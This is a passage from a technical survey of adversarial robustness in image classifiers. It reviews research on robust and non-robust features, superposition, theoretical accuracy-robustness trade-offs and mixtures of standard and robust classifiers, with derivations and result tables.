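Across the five datasets, discouraging non-robust features lowered accuracy by 2 to 12 points. Under AutoAttack, the adversarially trained networks kept 57% to 74% balanced accuracy, while the other networks fell to almost zero. Mouton and colleagues used only random targets, so leakage of robust features may have raised the non-robust scores somewhat, but a small leak could hardly explain 59.2% with nine classes.

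Non-robust features were less helpful when image quality changed. On images with blur, noise and similar corruptions, the adversarially trained network did better than the standard one on four of the five datasets. It scored 45.8% against 24.9% on PathMNIST, and 60.9% against 27.7% on a dataset of retinal scans. A developer who expects such changes might therefore prefer an adversarially trained network even without an attacker, and its lower accuracy on clean images would matter less.

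### Non-robust features entangled with robust ones

Non-robust features could be artefacts unrelated to the visible object, such as a faint texture that a camera adds to images of one class. They could also be small parts of the object, such as the texture of a dog's nose, which a small perturbation can alter without changing the dog's overall shape. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) calls features of this second kind entangled, because they respond to parts of the same patterns as robust features.

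Springer and colleagues combined the two constructions of Ilyas and colleagues. They trained classifiers on relabelled adversarial images so that they would learn only non-robust features. They then rebuilt the test images by matching the activations of a robust network, so that only robust features would predict the label. If non-robust features were independent artefacts, the classifiers should do no better than chance on these images.

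The table gives accuracy on the original test set and on test images rebuilt with networks of increasing robustness. Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and 11.1% on the nine-class ImageNet.

| Dataset | Labels in training | Original | Rebuilt, length 0.25 | Rebuilt, length 0.5 | Rebuilt, length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random target | 46.8 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Shifted class | 21.9 | 12.8 | 14.3 | 13.2 |
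| ImageNet | Random target | 49.2 | 24.6 | 28.6 | 31.4 |
| ImageNet | Shifted class | 38.3 | 21.8 | 24.4 | 23.7 |

The random-target classifiers were at least twice as accurate as guessing, but leakage could explain some of this. The shifted-class classifiers control for leakage, since any robust features they learned would push their accuracy below chance. They still scored above chance, which supports entanglement. On CIFAR-10 the margin is only 3 or 4 points, so the ImageNet result is more convincing.

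The test images may also contain some ordinary non-robust features. They were rebuilt by matching the activations of an adversarially trained network, and adversarial training reduces a network's sensitivity to such features but rarely eliminates it. If some of these features were copied into the images, the classifiers would score above chance even without any entanglement.

Other evidence from Springer and colleagues supports the main result. A standard CIFAR-10 classifier scored 79.9% on images rebuilt with a very slightly robust network, but 58.3% on images rebuilt with another standard network. It apparently shared more features with the slightly robust network. Attacks aimed at a particular wrong class also transferred much better when made on a slightly robust network.

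Entanglement between robust and non-robust features complicates the idea that clean and adversarial images need separate weights. If the same filters detect a nose's texture and help recognise the whole head, reducing a network's reliance on the texture could also weaken the robust feature, the head. Learning the robust feature could also improve filters that help on clean images.

### Sorting the channels of a layer

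Kim, Lee and Ro (2022), in *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck*, tried to separate robust from non-robust features inside a network. An information bottleneck limits how much information passes through a layer while keeping what the network needs for its prediction. Kim and colleagues applied one to the last convolutional layer of adversarially trained classifiers, separately for each image.

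1. Add random noise to every channel, with a strength $\sigma_k$ for channel $k$.
2. Adjust the strengths, but not the network's weights, to minimise the loss below.
3. Count a channel as robust if its noise variance $\sigma_k^2$ exceeds a threshold, and as non-robust otherwise.
4. Set one group of channels to zero and classify the image using only the other.

The loss is

$$L=L_{\text{CE}}+\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_k\left(\frac{1}{q_k}+\log q_k-1\right),\qquad q_k=\left(\frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_{z,k}}\right)^2$$

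Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the classification loss for the correct label, $\sigma_{z,k}$ is the natural variation of channel $k$, $q_k$ is the noise variance relative to the natural variance, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the bottleneck. The threshold is the largest natural variance of any channel. The reasoning is that a channel able to tolerate a lot of noise should also tolerate an attack.

For a VGG-16 network, this gave a clear division. For the attacked rows, Kim and colleagues chose the channels using the clean version of each image. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes.

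| Dataset | Images | All channels | "Robust" channels | "Non-robust" channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Clean | 79.7 | 99.9 | 34.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 44.7 | 99.4 | 20.6 |
| SVHN | Clean | 90.4 | 99.8 | 57.1 |
| SVHN | PGD | 48.9 | 97.9 | 32.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Clean | 34.0 | 83.1 | 7.5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | PGD | 16.1 | 77.6 | 4.7 |

The robust channels did far better than the whole network, even on clean images. A likely reason is that the procedure uses the correct label to choose the channels. Suppose two channels support "dog" with strengths of 2 and 1, and a third supports "cat" with a strength of 4. The network predicts "cat", but dropping the third channel changes the prediction to "dog". A procedure that uses the label can search for such channels in every image, so the channels it keeps reveal the label. Keeping the same channels would also help on the attacked image,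 even if they were not robust.

The loss function gives another reason for caution. The term in brackets is smallest when $\sigma_k$ equals $\sigma_{z,k}$, which never exceeds the threshold. At an exact minimum of the full loss, a channel can therefore pass the threshold only if further noise in it would lower the classification loss. Noise in such a channel helps the network reach the correct label, but this does not mean that an attacker cannot change the channel. Repeating the procedure with a wrong label would be a useful control. If the "robust" channels then predicted the wrong label, they would mainly reflect the label used to select them.

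The division into robust and non-robust channels also depends on $\beta$. As Kim and colleagues increased $\beta$, fewer channels counted as robust, and when it exceeded 5, the "non-robust" channels became more accurate than the robust ones in some networks. A threshold always produces two groups, even when the channels vary smoothly.

Attacks on a VGG-16 network suggest that its robust channels are also vulnerable, though less so than its non-robust ones. An attack designed to increase the gradients through the non-robust channels reduced the network's CIFAR-10 accuracy to 27.4%, while one that did the same through the robust channels reduced it to 35.9%.

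Even a perfect test of individual channels could miss features that a network keeps separate. Suppose a robust feature $r$ and a non-robust feature $n$ both equal 1 on a clean image, and one channel computes $r+n$ while another computes $r-n$.

| Image | $r$ | $n$ | First channel | Second channel | Average of the channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Attacked | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

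The attack completely changes both channels, so neither looks robust. But their average always equals $r$ and half their difference equals $n$, so the next layer can recover either feature exactly. The two features lie along separate directions in the layer's activations, even though each channel contains both.

### More features than neurons

Two channels can keep at most two features fully separate. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that this kind of limit is a major cause of adversarial images. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that are not quite perpendicular, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This does little harm when only a few features are active at once, as is usual for ordinary images.

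An attacker can make these small effects add up. Suppose the direction for "cat" has an inner product of 0.1 with each of 50 other directions. Activating one of these by 0.1 raises "cat" by only 0.01, but activating all 50 by 0.1 each raises it by 0.5. Attacks on later layers can build on the errors from earlier ones.

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in small models that compress 100 features into 20 hidden values and then reconstruct them. When features were active less often, the models packed more of them into the hidden values, which is called superposition, and became more vulnerable to attack, although vulnerability dropped temporarily when the models arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training, with equal weight on clean and adversarial inputs, reduced superposition. In one comparison, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the non-robust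 model as in the robust one.

Evidence from full-sized networks is less direct because researchers cannot directly measure or control superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few of many learned directions. These worked better on more robust ResNet-18 networks, as expected if robust networks have less superposition. PGD attacks also raised the average number of active directions in the last group of layers from 126 to 351. But adversarial training could make activations easier to rebuild for other reasons, and Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that superposition may be only one of several causes.

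They also explain the relabelling experiment differently. In their view, an attack towards "cat" activates a combination of useful features that interfere with "cat" in the original network, and a new network can learn something about real cats from that combination. Their experiments do not test this explanation. It would also need to account for why networks with other architectures learn from the same images, since the features in those networks might not interfere in the same way.

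Both accounts can be partly right. A dataset can contain faint patterns that predict the label, and a network can make these and other features more vulnerable by packing them too closely together. But the accounts suggest different reasons for the loss of clean accuracy. In Ilyas and colleagues' account, a robust network gives up non-robust features that the data contains. In Gorton and Lewis's, it has to keep features further apart, so it can represent fewer of them. A larger network could reduce the second loss but not necessarily the first.

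### From separate datasets to separate weights

The dataset experiments show that robust and non-robust features can each be enough to classify many clean images. They do not establish that one network can hold both kinds of feature, because each network was trained on a different dataset. A single network might compute both with the same filters, represent them in separate directions, or learn one at the expense of the other, and the training data alone cannot determine which.

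Robust and non-robust features can also share weights without interfering. In the example with $r+n$ and $r-n$, each channel carries both features, but a final layer can combine the channels to recover either one. The classifiers with separate normalisation layers are better evidence that this happens in practice, because their shared filters supported high clean accuracy on one path and robustness on the other. Superposition would still cause interference when the network has too few dimensions, even if the network always used the correct path.

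This weakens Dong and colleagues' inference from gradient conflict that a detector cannot distinguish robust from non-robust features. Testing that claim with simple classifiers on a frozen detector's features would require keeping the test images' labels hidden, which Kim and colleagues' procedure does not do.

None of these isolation experiments used a detector, and Mouton and colleagues name detection as a possible extension. The relabelling experiment could be adapted by attacking each object so that a standard detector assigns it the next class but predicts the same box. A new detector would be trained on these images with the shifted labels, then tested on clean images with the correct labels. To test localisation, the attack could shift every predicted box to the right by a fixed fraction of its width, and the new detector would be trained on the shifted boxes. On clean images, a detector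 that learned non-robust features would place its boxes correctly, while one that learned robust features would place them too far to the right. The results would show whether non-robust features help a detector locate objects as well as classify them.

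## Theory: when one classifier can be accurate and robust

A network with separate normalisation layers for clean and attacked images can be accurate on the former and robust on the latter only if someone chooses which layers to use for each image. Whether a network could make that choice from the image alone is partly a mathematical question. In one simple model of the data, no classifier of any size can be both highly accurate and robust. Other proofs show that a classifier can be both when the classes are far enough apart, or that the conflict arises because the classifier is too simple or because of how gradient descent trains it.

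### One robust feature and many weak ones

The negative result comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Their model has two equally common classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and $d+1$ features:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y&\text{with probability }p\\-y&\text{with probability }1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1)$$

The robust feature $x_1$ indicates the right class with probability $p$, for example 0.95. The other $d$ features are independent and normally distributed, with variance 1 and a small mean $\eta y$, so each one is only weakly correlated with the class.

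Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and $\eta$ is 0.03. Each weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. Their average has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so it has the right sign 99.87% of the time. A classifier that uses the average is therefore more accurate on clean data than one that uses the robust feature.

Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to $2\eta = 0.06$. Subtracting $0.06y$ from each weak feature moves its mean from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$. The weak features then have exactly the distribution they would have in the other class, and their average predicts the correct class only 0.13% of the time. The robust feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot change its sign, and it remains 95% accurate. If the limit is 0.015 instead, the average is still right 93.3% of the time, and at 0.03 it does no better than guessing.

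### The limit on every classifier

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no other classifier can escape this trade-off. Let $u$ be the probability that a classifier predicts the class that the robust and weak features both indicate, when they agree. Let $v$ be the probability that it sides with the weak features when they disagree. (Both are averages over the two classes.) On clean data the weak features indicate the true class, and the robust feature agrees with them with probability $p$:

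$$\text{clean accuracy}=pu+(1-p)v$$

After the attack, the weak features indicate the wrong class. The classifier is right if it sides with a correct robust feature, or if it rejects the class that both kinds of feature wrongly indicate:

$$\text{robust accuracy}\le p(1-v)+(1-p)(1-u)$$

This is an upper limit because a different attack might do more damage. If clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, then $p(1-u)+(1-p)(1-v)\le\delta$. Multiplying both sides by $p/(1-p)$ turns the second term into $p(1-v)$. It turns the first into $\frac{p^2}{1-p}(1-u)$, which is at least $(1-p)(1-u)$ because $p$ is at least one half. Therefore

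$$\text{robust accuracy}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p=0.95$, the factor is 19. The table gives the values the formulas allow for a classifier that always classifies clean data correctly when the two kinds of feature agree ($u=1$).

| How often the classifier sides with the weak features in a disagreement | Clean accuracy | Highest robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 95% | 95% |
| 20% of the time | 96% | 76% |
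| 80% of the time | 99% | 19% |
| Always | 100% | 0% |

Each additional point of clean accuracy lowers the upper bound on robust accuracy by 19 points. Neither more data nor removing gradient conflict would change this, because the bound applies to the full distribution and to any classifier, however it was trained. In a separate theorem about linear classifiers, Tsipras and colleagues show that adversarial training at this budget gives the weak features no weight. The resulting classifier has accuracy $p$ on both clean and attacked data, which is the best robust accuracy available, so the lost clean accuracy results from maximizing robustness and not from a failure of training.

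### Why a discriminator cannot help

An attacked example of class +1 whose robust feature is right has $x_1=+1$ and weak features with a mean of $-\eta$. So does a clean example of class −1 whose robust feature is wrong. The two have the same distribution and opposite labels, so a classifier that is right about 80% of one group is right about only 20% of the other. Adding a discriminator or an extra branch, or using a larger network, cannot change this, because the output still depends only on the image.

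A discriminator can label examples accurately without improving the system's accuracy. Suppose half of all examples are attacked, and a discriminator labels an example "attacked" whenever its robust and weak features disagree. These labels are right about 95% of the time. The system then uses the weak features for examples labelled "clean" and the robust feature for the rest. But the two kinds of feature agree in every example labelled "clean", so the robust feature would have given the same answer there. The system therefore always gives the robust feature's answer and scores 95% on both clean and attacked data, the same as it would without the discriminator.

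RobustDet failed for a more basic reason, since smaller attack steps were enough to fool its discriminator. But on data like these, even the best possible discriminator would not help.

The bound does not apply if someone tells the system which examples are attacked. It could then classify clean data using the average, with 99.87% accuracy, and attacked data using the robust feature, with 95% accuracy. Evaluators provide this kind of information when they choose a normalisation path for each test.

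The trade-off arises here even though robust and non-robust features are separate inputs, so clean accuracy can fall without the confusion between them that Dong and colleagues proposed.

### Distances between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that real images are not like this. They call a distribution $r$-separated if any two images from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, measured by the largest difference in any single pixel value. The table gives the smallest distances they found, converted to the 0 to 255 scale. They excluded a handful of duplicated or very noisy images.

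| Dataset | Usual budget | Between training images of different classes | Between a test image and a training image of another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25.5 | 188 | 207 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 54 | 56 |
| SVHN | 8 | 24 | 28 |
| ImageNet, nine broad classes | 1.3 | 46 | 57 |

Every measured distance between classes is more than twice the attack budget. Yang and colleagues prove that if images of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, some classifier is both accurate and robust to attacks smaller than $r$. This classifier measures the distance from an image to the nearest possible image of each class and picks the closest class. A clean image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from the others. An attack smaller than $r$ leaves it less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from the others, so the prediction stays correct. If the measured distance of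 54 held for all possible CIFAR-10 images, an attack with a budget of 8 would leave an image at most 8 from its own class and at least 46 from any other.

The Gaussian model does not meet the theorem's condition, because a normal distribution has no limits and the two classes overlap. But a sample from the model would easily meet it. With 10,000 weak features and 25,000 examples of each class, any two examples from different classes almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, while twice the budget is only 0.12. A classifier that memorised these examples could be accurate and robust on all of them, but no classifier can be both on new examples.

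Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns every image a class could contain, while their measurements cover only particular datasets. They argue that close pairs of images from different classes must be rare, since none appeared in the test sets. The Gaussian example shows that this is weak evidence when images have thousands of pixels, because an attacked image can be typical of another class without being near any collected image.

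They also trained ordinary networks with access to the test images. On CIFAR-10, one network reached 100% accuracy on clean test images and 99.99% on attacked ones. A standard architecture therefore has enough capacity to fit the dataset robustly, but training might not find such a network without seeing the test images.

Their results for normal training are more informative about gradient conflict. A network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 classified its training images very accurately, both clean and attacked with ten-step PGD.

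| Images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 99.8% | 93.5% |
| Test images | 83.5% | 43.5% |

A network with standard training scored 93.8% on clean test images. The shared weights fitted both the clean and adversarial versions of nearly all the training images, so any conflict between the two sets of gradients did not make the training tasks incompatible. The accuracy was lost on new images, and conflict could still have contributed to that by steering training towards weights that generalise badly.

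Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap. On SVHN, it raised the clean accuracy of a network trained with TRADES from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under PGD attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10, the most robust version of TRADES gained 3.7 points under attack but only 0.2 on clean images, so its clean accuracy was still 9 points below that of standard training. These figures come from single runs. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data.

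However, more data may not stop adversarial training from reducing clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy on MNIST with few training images but reduced it with the full dataset. This may be because a standard network needs many examples to learn which faint patterns are reliable, so it gains more from additional data than a robust network, which has to ignore those patterns.

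### Robust classifiers may need to be more complex

Even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, it may be too complex for the networks in use. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives two examples.

In one of Nakkiran's examples, each of $n$ inputs equals the label $y$ with probability 0.51 and $-y$ with probability 0.49. With 40,000 inputs, their sum has a mean of $800y$ and a standard deviation of about 200, so its sign almost always matches the label. An attacker who can change each input by one half can move the sum by 20,000 and reverse its sign. Nakkiran proves that every linear classifier is vulnerable in this way. Among classifiers that add up some of the inputs, those that use more inputs are more accurate on clean data but less robust. But a classifier that first rounds every input to +1 or −1 undoes the attack and loses no accuracy.

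Rounding would not work in the Gaussian model, where a weak feature can take any value and an attacked feature looks like a clean one. Nakkiran's example also shows that separation is sufficient but not necessary. Any sequence of +1s and −1s can occur in either class, so the classes overlap, but the rounding classifier makes almost no errors because ambiguous sequences are rare.

In Nakkiran's other example, a robust classifier exists but is practically impossible to compute. The input is a random string of bits $z$ and a faint number, $\epsilon g(z)$, where $g(z)$ is the label. A standard classifier can read the label from the faint number. An attacker can erase that number but cannot change the bits enough to matter, so a robust classifier has to calculate $g(z)$ from the bits. If $g$ is hard enough to compute, this takes time exponential in the length of the string. This is like having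 to recognise the object in a photograph after someone erases an invisible watermark that names it.

Nakkiran accepts that such a difficult function is unlikely in nature, and suggests that $g$ need only be too hard for networks of a given size. These examples prove that simplicity can cause a trade-off, but not that it does so for photographs.

von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, estimate how large a network has to be. They define a classifier's stability $S$ as the average distance from an image to the nearest point where the prediction changes. For a classifier with $P$ parameters, trained on $n$ examples with $d$ inputs each, they show that when $d$ is large

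$$S\lesssim\frac{C}{g}\sqrt{\frac{P}{nd}}$$

where $C$ is a constant and $g$ is the amount by which the training error falls below the lowest true error that any classifier of that kind could reach. High stability then requires about $nd$ parameters. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images of 3,072 values, that is roughly 154 million, although the unknown constant could change this figure a great deal. The requirement would also be lower if images vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels suggests.

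This result applies only to networks that fit their training labels better than the true pattern does, and so memorise some noise. It also concerns average distance, so a large network could be highly stable and still be vulnerable on many images. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, von Berg and colleagues found that wider networks were more stable and more accurate on test images.

### Features that gradient descent averages

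A network can also be large enough to be robust and still learn a fragile solution. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Feature Averaging* for data that form $k$ clusters, each belonging to one of two classes. The cluster centres are at right angles to one another and have length $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. Each example is a cluster centre plus Gaussian noise, and the two classes have similar numbers of clusters. The network has two layers, and gradient descent trains only the first, starting from small random weights.

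A robust solution would give each cluster its own neuron. Gradient descent instead makes every neuron respond to a nearly equal average of all the cluster centres in its class. This is accurate on clean data but much easier to attack. Ignoring noise and thresholds, the resulting score is the inner product of the input with the sum of one class's centres minus the sum of the other's. At a cluster centre, the score is $d$. The combined weight vector has length $\sqrt{kd}$, so the distance to the decision boundary is

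$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{kd}}=\sqrt{\frac dk}$$

With 10,000 inputs and 100 clusters, a perturbation of length 10 is enough to reach the boundary. The cluster centres are about 141 apart, so a classifier that kept them separate could resist perturbations of up to about 70. The attack slightly weakens every feature of the right class and slightly strengthens every feature of the wrong one, and the averaged neurons add up these small changes.

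Li and colleagues also prove that training the same kind of network to predict the cluster, not just the class, makes it learn the features separately. Its robustness then reaches the best possible order, $\sqrt d$, without adversarial training. They report that finer labels also improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

This supports the general idea that training can merge features that a network should keep separate. But each of the merged features is robust on its own, and the merging happens in ordinary training on clean data, so conflict with adversarial images cannot be the cause. The proof also depends on the cluster centres being at exact right angles to each other, and features in photographs probably overlap much more.

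### Unrestricted classifiers in recent theory

Making a classifier more complex cannot remove every trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The bound of Tsipras and colleagues holds for any classifier, although *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) describes it as a result about linear classifiers. Morris and colleagues also allow classifiers of unlimited complexity, and compare the decision boundary of the most robust one with that of the Bayes classifier, which makes the fewest errors on clean data. Within any bounded region, the two boundaries are at most a distance of order $\epsilon$ apart if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and of order $\sqrt\epsilon$ if it has corners. An earlier estimate of order $\epsilon^{1/(d+2)}$ was almost useless for images, because that expression equals 0.999 with $d = 3{,}072$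 inputs and a budget of $\epsilon = 0.03$.

A small shift in the boundary can still greatly reduce accuracy if most images lie close to it. In the Gaussian model, the averaging classifier's boundary is where the weak features average to zero, and nearly every example lies within 0.06 of it. The new theorem also doesn't cover that model, because it assumes smoothly varying densities and the model's robust feature takes only two values. The finite-data version of the theorem needs at least about $\epsilon^{-1.5d}$ examples, which, taken literally for CIFAR-10, is a number with thousands of digits.

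*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) gives a case in which adversarial training reaches the best possible robustness, but clean accuracy can still fall. The network is a simplified transformer that learns each new task from clean labelled examples in its input, without changing its weights. After adversarial training on many tasks, its robust error on a new task approaches the lowest any classifier could achieve. Standard training does not achieve this, even with unlimited data.

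The tasks have two classes with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$. The best weights for clean and for robust accuracy are

$$w_{\text{clean}}=\Sigma^{-1}\mu,\qquad w_{\text{robust}}=(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu$$

where $\tau$ grows with the budget. Adding $\tau$ to every variance greatly reduces the weight on faint, precise features and has less effect on strong, noisy ones. Suppose one feature has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, another has a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.01, and the attacker can make a change of total length 0.248.

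| Weights | Ratio of faint to strong feature weight | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for clean data | 20 | 98.7% | 50.5% |
| Best for attacked data | 1.19 | 89.1% | 80.1% |

No classifier can exceed 98.7% accuracy on clean data or 80.1% on attacked data, so a larger network would not raise either limit. The robust classifier loses clean accuracy because the classes overlap.

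### Images that only faint patterns identify

The positive and negative results are compatible because they make different assumptions about the data. The Gaussian model produces a trade-off because in 5% of clean examples the robust feature indicates the wrong class and only the weak features reveal the right one. If $p$ were 1, the robust feature alone would give perfect clean and robust accuracy. For real images, the trade-off therefore depends on how often the label is determined by patterns that an attack can reverse. If such images are common, any robust classifier must get many of them wrong. If they are rare, most of the lost accuracy must come from limited data, limited capacity or the training method.

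Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, similarly distinguishes perturbations that change an image's true class from those that do not. A change of 8 in each pixel rarely stops a person from recognising a bird, so most attacks on photographs leave the true class unchanged. Robust classification is therefore possible for most images, but not necessarily for those that were ambiguous before the attack.

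Nakkiran assumes that accurate and robust classifiers exist, since people seem to be both. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile patterns that people ignore. Human performance is good evidence that a classifier can be robust and fairly accurate, but not that it can match the clean accuracy of the best standard networks.

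One could estimate the share of ambiguous images by asking people to label clean test images that standard networks classify correctly but robust networks misclassify. If people usually labeled them correctly, the images would contain robust features that current networks fail to use, and better training could recover the lost accuracy. If people made the same mistakes as the robust networks, the correct labels would probably depend on faint patterns, although people might also overlook some robust features. The share may be higher in object detection, where small, blurred or partly hidden objects have fewer robust features.

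## Blending an accurate and a robust classifier

A developer can train one classifier for accuracy on clean images and another for robustness, then combine them by running both on every image and mixing their output probabilities, or by averaging their weights into a single network. Neither method needs a discriminator to recognise attacks, as RobustDet does, or a person to choose a path for each image, as separate normalisation layers do.

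### Why a mixture can resist attack

Let $g_i(x)$ be the probability that a standard classifier gives to class $i$, and $h_i(x)$ the probability from a robust one. Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, combine them with a fixed weight $a$ on the robust classifier:

$$p_i(x)=(1-a)\,g_i(x)+a\,h_i(x)$$

Suppose that, whatever change the attacker makes within the budget, the robust classifier gives the right class $y$ a probability at least $m$ higher than any other class. The standard classifier has no robustness, so in the worst case it gives a wrong class $i$ a probability of 1 and the right class 0. The right class's lead in the mixture is then

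$$p_y-p_i=(1-a)(g_y-g_i)+a(h_y-h_i)\ \ge\ -(1-a)+a\,m$$

This is positive whenever the margin $m$ exceeds $(1-a)/a$. For $a=0.7$, the threshold is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. For $a=0.5$, it is 1, which no margin can exceed, so the robust classifier must have more than half the weight.

The table shows three invented pictures of a bird with $a=0.7$. Each cell gives the probability of "bird", then of "cat".

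| Image | Standard classifier | Robust classifier | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked, robust classifier confident | 0, 1 | 0.75, 0.20 | 0.53, 0.44 |
| Attacked, robust classifier unsure | 0, 1 | 0.60, 0.30 | 0.42, 0.51 |
| Clean, robust classifier wrong | 1, 0 | 0.35, 0.50 | 0.55, 0.35 |

An attacker who fools the standard classifier must also push the robust classifier's margin below the threshold to defeat the mixture, as in the second row. In the third row, the robust classifier makes a mistake with little confidence, which lets the standard classifier correct it.

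The mixture therefore works best if the robust classifier is more confident when it is right under attack than when it is wrong on clean images. Bai and colleagues found this pattern in an adversarially trained ResNet-18 at a budget of 8. Its average margin was 0.77 on attacked images it classified correctly and 0.43 on clean images it got wrong. As $a$ rose past 0.5, the mixture's accuracy under an attack on the whole system quickly climbed from near zero to over 30%, about two thirds of the robust classifier's score.

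This difference in confidence does not always exist. In the Gaussian model, where no classifier can avoid the trade-off, the robust feature is always +1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only that feature is equally confident when it is right and when it is wrong.

Bai and colleagues mix the two classifiers' probabilities because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so an attack on the standard classifier can change any mixed probability by at most $1-a$. The raw scores that a network converts into probabilities have no such limit, so an attacker could make the standard classifier's scores large enough to outweigh the robust classifier's.

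The bound can also give a guaranteed radius. If each of the robust classifier's probabilities changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, a perturbation of length $r$ lowers its margin by at most $2Lr$. A mixture whose robust classifier has a clean margin of $m$ therefore keeps its prediction up to

$$r=\frac{m-(1-a)/a}{2L}$$

With $m=0.9$ and $a=0.7$, this is 52% of the radius guaranteed for the robust classifier alone.

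### Changing the confidence

*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) improves the mixture without retraining either classifier. It first replaces the standard classifier's probabilities with 1 for its chosen class and 0 for the rest. This removes differences in confidence, because standard classifiers are often more confident when an attack has fooled them than when they are right on clean images.

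They then widen the gap between the robust classifier's confident and unsure predictions. The method rescales its raw scores for each image to have mean 0 and variance 1, which gives $\mathrm{LN}(h)$, and transforms each score:

$$z=\mathrm{GELU}(\mathrm{LN}(h)+c),\qquad h'=s\,|z|^{p}\,\mathrm{sgn}(z)$$

GELU is a smooth function that leaves large positive values almost unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero. The power $p$ then enlarges high scores much more than low ones. On CIFAR-100, the settings were $s=0.612$, $c=-2.14$ and $p=3.57$. These turn a top score of 5 and a runner-up of 2 into 25.9 and almost 0, giving a margin close to 1. Scores of 3 and 2.9 become 0.16 and 0.09, and their margin is below 0.001 if the other 98 scores are near zero after the transformation.

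A short search sets the three values and the mixing weight:

1. Attack the robust classifier on a small set of images and record its scores where its margin is smallest.
2. Transform those scores with each of 512 combinations of $s$, $c$ and $p$.
3. For each combination, choose the threshold that 98.5% of the correctly classified attacked images exceed (99% for ImageNet). This fixes $a$.
4. Keep the combination that leaves the fewest of the robust classifier's clean mistakes above the threshold.

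The resulting values of $a$ were 0.999 on CIFAR-10, 0.986 on CIFAR-100 and 0.997 on ImageNet, so the thresholds were only 0.001, 0.014 and 0.003. The standard classifier can still change many predictions because the transformation makes the margins of low-confidence predictions so small.

The next table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack, with a budget of 8 on the CIFAR datasets and 4 on ImageNet.

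| Dataset | Standard classifier | Robust classifier | MixedNUTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.50 / 0.00 | 93.27 / 71.07 | 95.19 / 69.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.38 / 0.00 | 75.22 / 42.67 | 83.08 / 41.80 |
| ImageNet | 86.18 / 0.00 | 78.92 / 59.56 | 81.48 / 58.50 |

On CIFAR-100, the mixture gained 7.9 points on clean images and lost 0.9 under attack. The trade-off was worse on CIFAR-10, where it gained 1.9 points and lost 1.4. Adaptive smoothing, an earlier mixture by some of the same researchers, needs an extra trained network. With the same two classifiers on CIFAR-100, it scored 85.21% on clean images but only 38.72% under attack.

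MixedNUTS closed 49% of the clean-accuracy gap between the robust and standard classifiers on CIFAR-100, and 37% on CIFAR-10. It could not close more because the mixture cannot distinguish the robust classifier's confident mistakes from its confident correct predictions. Even with the best settings from the search, half of the robust classifier's mistakes on clean CIFAR-100 images had margins above the threshold, as did two thirds of those on CIFAR-10.

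Replacing the standard classifier's probabilities with ones and zeros also removes its gradients, which could produce gradient masking. Bai and colleagues therefore attacked the mixture using gradients from a smooth substitute that mostly bypassed the transformation. Without the bypass, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-100 appeared to be 42.97%, but a black-box attack fooled the mixture on 12 images that the gradient-based attacks had missed. With the bypass, accuracy fell to 41.80% and the black-box attack fooled the mixture on no additional images. These checks make the robustness scores much more credible than RobustDet's original ones.

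Mixing requires running two large networks. On CIFAR-10, they have 500 million parameters in total, compared with 267 million for the robust classifier alone. In a separate comparison, Bai and colleagues enlarged a network trained with TRADES to match the mixture's size, and its performance did not improve. However, they kept the original training schedule, which they suggest may not suit a larger network.

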